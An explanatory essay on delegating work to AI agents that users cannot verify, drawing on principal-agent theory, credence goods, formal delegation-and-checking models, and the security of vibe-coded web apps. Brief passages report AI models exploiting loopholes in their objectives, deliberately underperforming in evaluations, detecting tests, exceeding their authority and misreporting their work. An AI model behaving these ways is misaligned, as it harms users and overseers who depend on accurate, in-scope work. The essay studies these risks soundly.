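# Delegating tasks the user cannot verify

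## What it means to delegate work you cannot check

An AI agent carries out a task over several steps, using tools and acting on files, accounts or services, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. People now give agents work that they could not do themselves, and then have to decide whether to rely on the result. For example, the owner of a small shop wants customers to book appointments and pay for them online. She describes the site in a few sentences, and the agent writes the program, sets up a customer database, connects a payment company and puts the site on the internet. The owner books a test appointment, pays with her own card and sees the money arrive. She now knows that one booking went through, but not whether a stranger could read her customers' addresses, or whether a customer who taps the button twice on a slow connection pays twice, and she would not know where to look.

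It is hard to say exactly how common such cases are. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved people taking on work outside their own occupation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its programming agent, Claude Code, which show that users delegated a task in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and in 39% by that August. Neither figure measures how often users delegate work they cannot check, and many Claude Code users are programmers who can read the code it writes.

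### Delegation, advice and the principal-agent problem

Delegating means handing over a task and the authority to carry it out while still bearing the consequences. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that this is more than dividing a job into parts, because it assigns responsibility and authority and so raises the question of who answers for the outcome. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2026) answers with a principle from ordinary management, that managers "delegate execution, not accountability". For example, if a shop has its booking site built for it and the site leaks addresses, customers will complain to the shop.

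Asking for advice is different from delegating. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, separates assistive systems, which help a person who still acts for themselves, from agentic systems, which act in the person's name, such as a Microsoft product that books restaurants and buys tickets in the background. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much of each occupation's work agents could take over, makes nearly the same distinction in its scoring rubric, where assistance means that a human stays involved at each step and produces the output.

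If the owner had asked a chatbot how to build her site, she would have had to carry out the instructions herself. She would probably have got stuck, which would have shown her where her understanding stopped. An agent does the work for her, so she loses that signal, and the work takes effect whether or not anyone has understood it. A person can follow written advice blindly too, but they still have to carry out the steps themselves. Users also delegate decisions they never mention. Mittal and colleagues point out that people give agents short, loose instructions and the agent fills in the rest. The owner never mentioned double payments, so the agent decided how to handle them, well or badly.

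Economists have long studied the general form of this difficulty as the principal-agent problem. A principal hands a task to an agent (a person, in the original theory) who has different motives and knows more about the work, and who can therefore withhold information or put their own interests first. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda. They add that things can still go wrong, because developers may train a system on an imperfect objective, and the system may then exploit loopholes in the score and miss the purpose behind it. They also note that, in controlled settings, language models have deliberately underperformed in evaluations and detected that they were being tested, so the claim that agents have no hidden agenda offers only weak reassurance.

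The owner's problem does not depend on how that debate is resolved. The principal-agent problem combines divergent motives with unequal knowledge, and unequal knowledge alone is enough to cause hers. A well-meaning agent that forgets to protect the customer records leaves them as exposed as a devious one would. Divergent motives also do not always rule out delegation. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) observe that people sensibly entrust their savings to advisers who charge unwelcome fees, and their health to doctors who give them less time than they would like, because these experts are so much more competent than they are. In their formal model, the decision to delegate depends on the agent's accuracy, how closely its aims match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the problems it can access and solve. The principal is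 uncertain about all three.

### What "cannot verify" means

Verifying delegated work means finding out whether it is correct and fit for its purpose, not just whether it looks right. A person cannot verify a piece of work if they cannot check it themselves, with the knowledge, time and money they have, well enough to have a fair chance of catching an error that matters before they have to rely on the result.

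Each clause of that definition affects which tasks it covers. A security engineer who owned the same shop could verify the site. The owner herself can verify the page with the opening hours, but not the payments. She might learn to read the program with two winters of evening classes, but she has only an afternoon. A check that comes too late may be no use, because some actions can't be undone. Tomašev and colleagues include financial trades, deleted databases and emails to outsiders among them. Paying a professional to look at the site is a substitute check, which doesn't rely on the owner's own expertise but leaves her with the task of judging the professional.

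The inability to check work comes in degrees. Clicking through the site will nearly always reveal a dead button but almost never an unprotected database. A person's verification reliability is how likely they are to detect an error for a given amount of effort. How high it must be to count as "a fair chance" depends on what is at stake. The owner can tolerate a weaker check on a page of photographs than on a page that takes card payments.

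Tomašev and colleagues treat verifiability as a characteristic of the task, like its complexity and cost, but it seems to depend on the person checking the work as well. The study by Ma and colleagues is good evidence for this. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same agent, data and assignment, which the company had once used in hiring data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The assignment told them that the data didn't record who had left, so they had to construct a stand-in for leaving from the other columns. Left to itself, the agent builds the stand-in and then predicts it from the same columns used to construct it. The model's reported accuracy of about 90% or more then shows only that it has recovered the rule used to build the stand-in, not that it can predict who will leave.

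Of the 15 notebooks that presented a trained model, 11 had this flaw. Two experts noticed it in their own work, but no novices did. Everyone had the same task, so the difference must lie in the people. The study is small and meant as a source of hypotheses, and two experts noticing the flaw is not a strong result for expertise. But it does show one task in which some people could spot the flaw and others could not.

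### Five sources of the inability

Tasks can be hard to verify for quite different reasons. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. At least five of these reasons are worth distinguishing when delegating, because the remedy for one often does nothing for another.

A user may have the evidence but lack the expertise to understand it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, only one of ten novices could explain which features their own model used, compared with four of seven experts. A designer who distrusted the agent but had to rely on it told the researchers, "There is so much that I don't know!"

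Some defects do not show in anything the user can see or try out. The circular model is an especially nasty example, because its defect made the visible result look better. Hidden defects may also be the more serious ones. Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced users descriptions of ways in which agents fail, such as exceeding their authority or misreporting what they did. The failures that users rated most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice, although the study did not measure how often users detect them. Users who had met a failure before rated it easier to notice, which suggests that those who have not are less prepared for it.

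Feedback on delegated work can arrive late. A mistake in a tax return may surface when an auditor writes to the user, perhaps years after the filing. The user would recognise the error then, but may already have filed several more returns prepared the same way.

**The user may not know what a correct result would have to satisfy.** *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of buying a fridge. A buyer who wants the best fridge for their own long-term purposes cannot write down a precise condition that the best fridge, and only that one, would meet. Similarly, the shop owner cannot check for compliance with card companies' rules for merchants if she has never heard of them. Being told the requirement does not always solve the problem. In the attrition study, three of the eight experts and five of the twelve novices could not say afterwards whether their data recorded who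 had left. Matters of taste are different, because the owner is the best judge of whether she likes a logo.

**Checking can take as much work as doing the task.** In these cases the user may be fully competent. An accountant who has an agent categorise 4,000 receipts can check every one, but then the agent has saved very little work. A comment on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* argues for separating tasks that are merely expensive to verify from the rest, and predicts that AI will take them over much sooner. The distinction seems fair for users too, since spending more money or checking a sample of the receipts will help the accountant, but neither will help the shop owner who can't read code.

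The booking site suffers from the first four at once, which is part of why it makes such an awkward case.

### Why checking is sometimes far easier than doing

Many people think none of this should be too worrying, because judging work is easier than producing it. Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses the standard example of sudoku. Solving a puzzle takes many attempts to satisfy many constraints, but checking a completed grid only requires seeing whether each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits from 1 to 9. The check is easy because the rules are fully known in advance and everything they refer to is on the page, so it makes no difference how the solver arrived at the grid.

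The advantage shrinks if either feature is missing, as Wei points out. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking someone else's data-processing program takes about as much work as writing one. Some things are much harder to check than to produce. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

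Choosing a statistical test belongs near this troublesome end. Ma and colleagues had to choose one to test whether participants who understood their work had finished less of it. Those participants completed 30.4% of the required output on average, against 76.1% for those with low understanding, with a p-value of .015 (a difference that large would be rare if understanding made no difference). They used a test that compares ranks because their scores piled up at the ends of the scale and so did not fit the bell-shaped pattern that the more familiar t-test assumes. An unsuitable test would also have produced a p-value, and a layperson could not tell from the output whether the test was suitable. Checking that requires knowing how the data look and what each test assumes, which amounts to making the choice again.

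So the maxim that checking is easier than doing needs care. People find it credible partly because of computer science, where NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* remarks that this supports only the claim that verifying a solution is easier than finding one when verification is easy. That is a much weaker claim, and it doesn't cover choosing a fridge, which is hard to check.

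Wei says that engineers take years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but "any layperson" can quickly verify that the site is working. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) also lists coding among the tasks that are easy to check, since one can run the program, but adds that this is true of larger systems only "to an extent". The shop owner can verify that her site does what she wants when people use it as she does. She cannot establish, by trying it on her phone, that it also behaves properly in every other possible use, including those she never imagined. A defect that somebody else has already found is easier for her to check. If a friend shows her that one customer can open another customer's bookings, she needs no training to see that it is true.

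Preparation can make checking easier. Wei mentions answer keys for mathematics competitions and test cases for programs, which let anyone check a solution quickly. Somebody still has to write the tests and know that they cover enough. Wei is mainly interested in training, and he proposes a "verifier's law": the more easily developers can verify solutions to a task, the more easily they can train AI to do it. The developer does this verifying, though, not the user. A company may train an agent on thousands of programs with excellent tests, and the agent may then build a very good site for an owner who has no tests, so her inability to check the site is not evidence that it is bad.

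### Search, experience and credence goods

Buyers were in this position long before there were agents, and economists have terms for it. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality buyers learn through use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after receiving them. Repairs and medical treatments are the usual examples, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) includes the provision of software as an example in its first sentence.

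They also point out that the literature uses two definitions. Under the first, buyers do not know what they need, although they can feel the benefit of what they get. Under the second, buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. Delegated work can have both problems. The owner does not know what protection her site needs and could not tell whether the agent had provided it.

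Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain the first definition with a car repair. The customer can observe only whether the problem is still there. If it is gone, they cannot tell whether the mechanic did the right repair or a needlessly large one. A customer who could diagnose the car might have no credence problem, so here too the difficulty depends on the person. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also report a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

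Most delegated work does not fall into a single class. Its parts do.

| | Open to inspection beforehand | Shows in use | Often stays hidden afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking app | Layout, wording, prices | Whether ordinary bookings and payments go through | Whether outsiders can read customer records |
| Legal brief | Length, tone, format | Whether the court accepts the filing | Whether a stronger argument went unused |
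| Tax return | Names, totals, refund claimed | Whether the refund arrives | Whether every deduction is lawful, or a larger one was available |

The results a user can see can mislead them about the parts they can't check. A tax refund feels like confirmation that the return was correct, although it may only mean that nobody has examined the return yet. Even a court's judgment leaves the quality of a legal brief in doubt, because good briefs sometimes lose and bad ones sometimes win. The economists' theory applies less well to agents in one respect. Much of it concerns the temptation to cheat that arises when a mechanic both diagnoses the fault and profits from the repair, but an agent can skimp on a site or run up a bill without any such motive.

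### Two situations that look similar

A user who can check the work but doesn't is in a different position from one who can't, even if both end up with the same bad notebook. Ma and colleagues observed a senior data scientist who passed the whole assignment to three subordinate agents, looked at none of the intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the output. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this as a general hazard of handing work over, which lets people get more done but disengages them from the output. It advises them to verify selectively and to take the work back when something looks off. That is good advice for the data scientist, but a novice who followed it would see nothing wrong with the same notebook, however closely they looked.

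Delegating work you cannot check is a different problem from giving an agent too much access. Suppose the owner asks an agent to correct the opening hours, and it uses its access to refund every customer as well. The agent had far too much authority, but its work was easy to check, and she will notice the refunds by evening. Mittal and colleagues treat overstepping authority as a separate failure, and cite research in which users regretted it even when the final output was a success. The reverse happens when an agent with access to a single spreadsheet fills it with plausible errors. Wide access makes an undetected mistake more harmful, but restricting access does not help anyone detect it.

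### Some hard cases

The definition rightly counts an expert working outside their own subfield as a layperson, because the relevant expertise is the kind the task requires. Job titles are a poor guide to that expertise. Of the eight people whom Ma and colleagues classed as experts in data science, three were not data scientists by profession. A tax lawyer reading an agent's patent filing is more likely than a shopkeeper to catch an error, partly because the lawyer knows roughly what a filing should contain and whom to ask. The definition allows for degrees, so the lawyer can have this advantage and still count as a layperson on patents.

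A user who can check each part of a task may still be unable to check the whole. In the attrition task, constructing a stand-in for leaving and predicting an outcome from workplace data are each acceptable steps, but the error is in how they relate. Someone who approved them one at a time would have approved a worthless model. By the definition, this person has verified the steps but cannot verify the model. Any proposal to make delegation safe by cutting tasks into checkable pieces must account for such cases.

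The most uncomfortable case is the user who wrongly believes that they can check, because a person who knows that they cannot may at least look for help. The definition depends on how likely a person is to catch an error, not on their own estimate of that likelihood, so these users still count as unable to verify their work. Two designers in the same study completed every required part of the assignment and then scored zero on questions about what they had made. A user's confidence is a poor guide to whether they can check. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were markedly more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no better.

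### Dependence on experts

Spinellis tells managers not to delegate work they cannot evaluate. His example is Barings, the 230-year-old British bank that collapsed in 1995 after the trader Nick Leeson concealed enormous losses. The inquiry found, among other failings, that the bank's managers had not understood the work they had delegated.

If everyone had to follow this rule, though, it would forbid most of modern life. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believes without possessing the evidence, from the dangers of smoking to the state of his carburettor. He says the layperson has not done the inquiry that would supply the evidence and is not competent to do it. They cannot assess the evidence the expert has gathered, and may not even understand it. Still, Hardwig argues, the layperson's belief can be rational if they have good reasons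 to think that the expert has good reasons. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. Other philosophers object that an expert's word is itself evidence, but either way the layperson's grounds depend on the expert's.

Experts also rely on work they cannot check. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors on short-lived "charmed" particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. Spinellis's rule makes sense for a bank, which can employ somebody who understands trading, but individuals cannot be expected to follow it when even physicists cannot do so within physics.

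When the expert is an AI agent, the owner's reasons for trusting the work still concern its source and not the work itself, as they would if she had hired a programmer. Hardwig concedes that a layperson can expose only the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, and that asking other experts extends the dependence without ending it. Alvin Goldman later looked for clues that a novice might still use to choose between experts. But with an agent, the support behind the expert changes. Hardwig worries little about biased or dishonest specialists when they deal with their peers, because among peers "they will be found out". His layperson also has reasons to believe that a particular person has trained and inquired for a long time. Spinellis notes that we have learned to spot evasion and inexperience in people, but not fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise. An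 agent is also less likely than a conscientious employee to hesitate or object, and it can repeat one misunderstanding thousands of times.

Hardwig says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. The physics paper had such people, scattered over several laboratories, but the booking site may have none. The agent may have tested its program thoroughly, but the owner has only its report that it did, and quite possibly no human has ever read the code. She can still have reasons to rely on the site, such as the agent's record on similar sites, if she can find one, but she can't easily tell whether that record applies to hers.

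## How the ability to check changes the decision to delegate

Checking an agent's work takes effort, and it helps only if the person who finds an error can do something about it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes both facts in a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result. The model is meant for employees, such as radiologists, who could do the work themselves. The shop owner could not, so the model needs changing to fit her case, but much of it still applies.

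### The worker's two choices

For a single task, the worker chooses two numbers between 0 and 1: d, the probability of giving the task to the AI, and s, the effort they put into checking what it returns. The worker alone would succeed with probability p_w, and the AI alone with probability p_a. In the basic version, a result is either right or wrong.

The detection function φ(s) is the chance that a worker who puts effort s into checking notices a wrong result. It is zero with no effort and rises more slowly as effort increases, because the worker catches the glaring mistakes in the first few minutes. One common form is φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs), where α is the worker's verification reliability. At full effort (s = 1), a worker with an α of 3 catches 95% of errors and a worker with an α of 1 catches 63%. A worker with an α of 0 catches no errors at any level of effort.

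A worker who finds an error throws the AI's result away and does the task again from scratch. The overall chance of success is therefore

p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

A task can succeed in three ways: the worker does it correctly, the AI does it correctly, or the AI fails but the worker notices and then gets it right. Suppose the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the worker delegates without checking, the success rate is 65%. If the worker catches half of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, the rate rises to 78%, which is higher than either achieves alone. But if the worker catches fewer than 38% of the errors, delegating succeeds less often than the worker would alone.

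Doing the task costs the worker C_w in time and effort. Running the AI costs C_a, usually next to nothing, and checking costs C_v(s). A worker who keeps the task pays only C_w. A worker who delegates it should expect to pay

C_v(s) + C_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w

and the overall expected cost, cost(d, s), is the average of the two, weighted by the chances of keeping the task and of delegating it. The last term in the formula is easy to overlook. Whoever catches an error has to pay for the checking and then for the whole task as well. If b is the worker's benefit from success and ℓ the loss from failure, the worker chooses d and s to make

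U(d, s) = b p(d, s) − ℓ(1 − p(d, s)) − cost(d, s)

as large as possible. The employer has a similar formula, with more to gain and lose from the result and less concern for the worker's effort. By "worker quality" Huang and colleagues mean the value that the employer gets once the worker has made the choice that suits the worker.

### Three ways of working, with sudden switches between them

For a given checking effort s, the worker's utility is linear in d. The worker therefore does best by always delegating if delegating is worth more than doing the task oneself, and by never delegating if it is worth less. An intermediate d can be optimal only if the two are worth exactly the same. That leaves three regimes: doing the task oneself (d = 0), delegating without checking (d = 1, s = 0) and delegating with checking (d = 1, s > 0).

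A small difference in effort can switch a worker from never delegating to always delegating. In the default settings that Huang and colleagues use for their plots, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the AI is free. Delegating without checking is therefore worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, while doing the task oneself is worth 4.5 minus the effort. Suppose two invented workers are both too poor at checking for it to be worthwhile. One needs 1.3 units of effort to do the task, which leaves 3.2, so this worker never delegates. The other needs 1.5 units, which would leave only 3.0, so this worker always delegates and delivers correct work 65% of the time instead of 75%.

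The switch is abrupt partly because the model is linear in the share delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of that share, the switch becomes smoother, with a range in which the user delegates only part of the work, but the three regimes remain. The abrupt version seems more natural for a single job like the booking site, which the owner either gives to the agent or does not.

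Checking is worthwhile when what Huang and colleagues call the verification surplus is positive:

Φ(s) = (1 − p_a)((b + ℓ)p_w − C_w)φ(s) − C_v(s)

An error occurs with probability 1 − p_a, and a worker who checks notices it with probability φ(s). Redoing the task then offers a p_w chance of turning a loss of ℓ into a gain of b, at a cost of C_w. The value of checking is the expected net gain from redoing the task, minus the cost of the check. People who can do the task quickly themselves have more reason to check delegated work, because correcting an error takes them less time.

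### How better AI or better checking can make things worse

A better AI can make the work worse even when the worker reasons correctly. Take another invented worker, who is poor at checking and needs 1 unit of effort to do the task. Doing the task is worth 3.5 to this worker and delegating it unchecked is worth 3.1, so the worker does it. The company then buys a better AI, which succeeds 70% of the time. Unchecked delegation is now worth 3.8 to the worker, who switches to it. The success rate falls from 75% to 70%. By default, the employer values success at 14 and failure at −12, and counts only 0.3 of each unit of the worker's effort, so the value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

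Better checking can also leave the employer worse off. Suppose a worker needs 1.25 units of effort to do a task, and a little training raises their verification reliability from 0.25 to 0.26. (The default settings use a slightly different detection function, with reliability running from 0 to 1.) Before the training, the worker did the task themselves. Afterwards, they are very slightly better off delegating it and checking lightly, which catches 23% of the AI's errors. The success rate then drops from 75% to 71%, and the employer's value falls from 7.1 to 6.3. Reliability would have to reach about 0.39 for the employer to come out ahead.

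Over a wider range of abilities, checking well matters more than working fast. For a slow worker who needs 4 units of effort but checks with a reliability of 1, the value rises from 6.3 without AI to 8.1 with it. For the quick worker from earlier, who needs 1.5 units and cannot check, it falls from 7.05 to 4.9. Huang and colleagues call this verification amplification. They derive it from these formulas, not from experiments on who gains from AI.

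Neither of the surprising declines can happen in the model once the AI is at least as reliable as the worker and cheaper to run, because switching to it no longer lowers the success rate. They can happen only while the AI is good enough to be tempting but still worse than the person using it. That was never the case for the shop owner, since any competent agent writes better software than she does.

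The declines also require two parties with different stakes. Someone who does the work for themselves and judges the AI correctly cannot lose by having access to it, because they can always choose not to use it. This offers the owner some reassurance, but she may be wrong about how good the agent is. Huang and colleagues find that harmful delegation spreads when workers believe the AI succeeds 70% of the time and the true rate is 65%, and a person who cannot check results has few ways to correct such a belief. The owner also does not bear all the losses. If the site leaks addresses, her customers are in the employer's position, with a lot at stake and no say in how carefully she checks.

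### An illustration from radiology

Huang and colleagues show how the model's quantities might be estimated from real data. They use Collab-CXR, a dataset in which 33 clinicians read X-rays from 324 cases, both with and without an AI's predictions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. A reading counts as a success only if it matches the expert labels on all 14 conditions. On 38 cases, one clinician's success rate was 0.447 alone and 0.395 with the AI, while the AI's own rate was 0.368. Solving the success formula for φ with these rates and d = 1 gives a detection rate of 0.093. By this estimate, the clinician caught about one in eleven of the AI's errors and would have done better to ignore it, as the model also implies.

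The three rates come from a very small sample, with 17, 14 and 15 successes out of 38. The detection rate therefore rests on one extra success, and a second would have doubled it. Huang and colleagues also left out cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI, since their model has no room for false alarms. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and the checking cost comes out lower only after they subtract an estimate of the time spent on the interface. They infer what success was worth to the clinician by assuming that the observed checking effort was optimal. They describe the exercise as mapping data to parameters, not as testing the model's causal claims, which it could hardly do.

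### When the user could not do the work anyway

The owner lacks two things that the model treats separately. For hidden defects her α is close to zero, so she will not notice them. Her p_w is also close to zero, so she could not repair them if she did. It might seem that a friend who points out the defects would solve most of her problem. In the model as it stands, this would not help at all. With p_w = 0 the verification surplus becomes

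Φ(s) = −(1 − p_a)C_w φ(s) − C_v(s)

which is negative for any effort above zero. Checking never pays, and sharper checking can even make it worse, because every error she discovers commits her to a hopeless attempt at writing the program herself.

Huang and colleagues exclude this case by restricting their model to workers for whom doing the task unaided is worth at least zero, which rules out anyone with no chance of success. In their nearest variant, workers have limited time. Some then lack the time to do the task themselves, and those who are bad at checking delegate without checking, so the region of lower quality grows. But even in this variant, workers redo the task when they find an error.

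Checking is useful even when the user cannot redo bad work herself, as long as she can discard it or pass it to someone competent. A business owner who learns that her website exposes customer records can take it down and go back to taking bookings by telephone, or she can pay a programmer to fix it.

The following example is invented, and its figures are not estimates of anything. A working site is worth 8 to the owner, and the agent builds a sound one 65% of the time. If a check finds an error, she discards the site at no cost and ends up with zero, as if she had never started. The check costs c, catches a share q of the errors and never rejects a sound site. Delegating is then worth

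b p_a − ℓ(1 − p_a)(1 − q) − c

| | Faulty site costs 6 | Faulty site costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.1 | −15.8 |
| Check costing 1 that catches half the errors | 3.15 | −6.3 |
| Check costing 1 that catches 90% | 4.0 | 2.1 |

When a faulty site costs 6, she should delegate with or without a check, and the weaker check saves her barely more than it costs. When a faulty site costs 60, delegating without a check is a bad mistake. The weaker check then saves her 9.5, far more than it costs, but she should still not delegate, because the errors it misses cost too much. A check can therefore be well worth buying for someone who delegates, yet not make delegating worthwhile. In this example, a check has to catch at least 80% of the errors before she does better than with no site at all.

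False alarms matter more to a layperson than the example allows. An expert can see when sound work has been rejected, but a layperson has to throw it away or pay somebody to look at it. A check that rejects every site catches all the errors but has a value of −1. If the 90% check also rejected half of the sound sites, its value with the larger loss would fall from 2.1 to −0.5.

She may also have a better option than abandoning a rejected site. Suppose a programmer would build a sound one for 6. Hiring the programmer from the start is worth 2, while trying the agent first, with the 90% check, and hiring the programmer only if the check finds an error is worth 2.7. She could instead tell the agent to try again. With the same check, allowing one further attempt is worth about 2.8 if the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but an agent that overlooked the customer records once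 may well overlook them again. With the weaker check, another attempt is worth −6.3.

A user can discard delegated work without consequences only before it has effects she cannot undo. For a website, that means before customers start using it, and for an agent that sends payments or emails, it may mean before the agent acts at all.

### How reliable an agent must be if nobody checks

The break-even point for unchecked delegation follows from the same payoffs. If p is the agent's chance of success, delegating is worth bp − ℓ(1 − p), and this is positive when

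p > ℓ/(b + ℓ)

With a benefit of 8 and a loss of 6, the agent has to succeed more than 43% of the time for delegating to be worthwhile. With a loss of 60 it has to succeed more than 88% of the time, and with a loss of 600, nearly 99%. The rule assumes that using the agent is free and that the user gets zero if she leaves the task undone. If she has to file a tax return by Friday, leaving it undone carries a loss too, and a less reliable agent may be worth the risk.

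A check lowers the success rate the agent needs for delegation to be worthwhile. With a loss of 60, the check that catches 90% of errors lowers the required rate from 88% to 50%, even after the user pays for it. The check that catches half lowers it only to 82%. Improving the agent and improving the check are therefore partly interchangeable, and a user with no usable check depends entirely on the quality of the agent.

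The owner cannot easily know p. A user who can check the work learns p over time by counting how often the work is wrong, but the owner sees only the obvious failures. If nine sites out of ten appear to work, but three of those nine have an open database, she will think that the agent succeeds 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%. With a loss of 60, that error would lead her to delegate when she should not. She can still use the rule in reverse, to work out how reliable the agent would have to be for delegation to be worthwhile. If the answer is 99%, she may notice that she has no grounds for believing the agent is that reliable.

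### If doing gets cheaper faster than checking

Huang and colleagues consider one worker and one task, with the worker's abilities fixed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider a whole economy over time. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can.) They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it is the difficulty of the task divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as these accumulate. The cost to verify it is

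wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

where the feedback delay is the time that the truth takes to come out. An error in a program's grammar shows up within milliseconds, but a bad investment in a young company may take years. The delay raises the cost even if the inspection itself is quick, because whoever approves the work remains responsible for it in the meantime. Experienced people can partly make up for this by foreseeing how things will turn out.

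Because computing power can grow much faster than human experience, Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of automating tasks to fall much faster than the cost of verifying them. They define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap is a rough measure, as they partly acknowledge, because the two shares may cover different tasks. If agents can cheaply do 70% of tasks and people can afford to verify 60%, but only 40% are in both groups, the gap is 10 percentage points, yet agents could be doing 30% of all tasks without anyone being able to afford to check them. Catalini and colleagues call the area where tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone". The booking site belongs there, at least when a small shopkeeper is paying for the check.

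They expect people to delegate such tasks anyway, because whoever deploys an agent keeps the gain while other people bear much of the risk. In the invented example, suppose that a faulty site does 60 units of damage, 2 to the owner and 58 to her customers. Unchecked delegation is then worth 4.5 to her, and paying for the 90% check would reduce this to 4.1, so she skips it. When everyone's losses are counted, delegation produces a gain of 2.1 with the check and a loss of 15.8 without it. Catalini and colleagues obtain the same result for firms, whose spending on verification shrinks towards the minimum as the share of the damage they have to pay for approaches zero. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, quotes Catalini comparing the hidden risk to "technical debt", the future repair work that programmers build up when they take shortcuts.

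The supply of people who can check may also shrink. People learn to recognise bad work partly by doing routine work, which firms automate first. In the simplest version of the theory, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work or simulated practice, and fades at a steady rate. If the hours of routine work halve and nothing replaces them, experience eventually halves too, and the cost of verifying every task doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". When the remaining experts correct the agents, they also produce data that helps to automate more of their own work.

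Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly replaced people's work, while employment held up or grew where AI mostly assisted them. This fits the first step of the argument, that firms are hiring fewer beginners, but it does not show that the next generation will be worse at catching errors. It would take years to find that out.

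The rest of the paper is theoretical and does not estimate the two cost curves. It cites a programming benchmark on which accuracy rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year, but this concerns only the cost of doing, and the paper gives no comparable series for the cost of checking. It also names forces that could prevent the bad outcome, such as training by simulation and tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to inspect. Whether the gap widens depends on how strong these forces are, which the theory does not determine.

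Some of the theory's definitions make it hard to test. Once a machine can run a check, such as an automatic test of a program, Catalini and colleagues count the check as execution, not human verification. So if software took over more than nine tenths of all checking, the rest would still count as scarce human verification, and the theory would still seem to hold. They do allow for AI systems that check other AI systems at falling cost, but they assume a large penalty because both may make the same mistakes. The theory doesn't establish how large that penalty is. In the core model, losing experienced people makes checking more expensive, but in an extension, wages rise faster than experience does, and taken literally that formula makes checking cheaper when experience declines.

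The theory can still be tested if people allow any method of catching errors, including automatic ones, when they measure the cost of catching a given share. The central claim would be false if that cost fell as quickly as the cost of doing the work, over several years and for long and consequential tasks as well as short ones. The claim about juniors would be false if people who had never done the routine work caught errors as well as those who had. The account of incentives would be wrong if firms that pay for all the damage they cause checked no more than firms that pay for none of it.

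*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) disputes that checking is the main constraint. It argues that even with perfect checks, the human effort a project needs would grow in proportion to its size, because someone has to specify the parts that are new. A person who can tell whether a result is correct may still not know what to ask for. The owner, for example, has never heard of the card companies' rules and so could not have asked the agent to follow them. If verification is the main constraint, human hours per project should fall steeply in fields where checking comes to take almost no effort. If specification is, they should level off at the time needed to decide what is wanted.

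## Software built by people who cannot read code

The shop owner who described a booking site to an agent and accepted the program without reading its code was vibe coding. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) defines this as producing software by describing it in ordinary language, judging the result mainly by running it, and asking the AI again when something goes wrong. Lovable, a platform that builds web applications from descriptions, reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). Deng, Fan and Meng also collected 9,041 vibe-coded programs with public code. Nearly all were web applications, and the typical one had about 8,000 lines of code and took eight days from first change to last.

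### What a non-programmer can and cannot test

Besides making ordinary bookings, the owner can test some things that ought to fail, if she thinks of them. Deng and colleagues found an application whose sign-in routine looked up the visitor's email address and let them in without checking the password. The agent had left a note in the code to add the check later but never added it. An owner who always typed her correct password would not notice the fault, but she could find it by entering a wrong one.

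A user who tests the site by clicking around will miss an open database, secret keys for paid services left somewhere public, and weaknesses that appear only when someone sends the site input designed to break it.

The open database is the typical case. Suppose the agent stores the bookings with Supabase, a popular service that hosts databases for websites. A customer's browser has to reach that database, so the page's code contains the database's address and a key, which any visitor can read. This is normal, and the key is safe to publish as long as the database also has row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each visitor may read or change.

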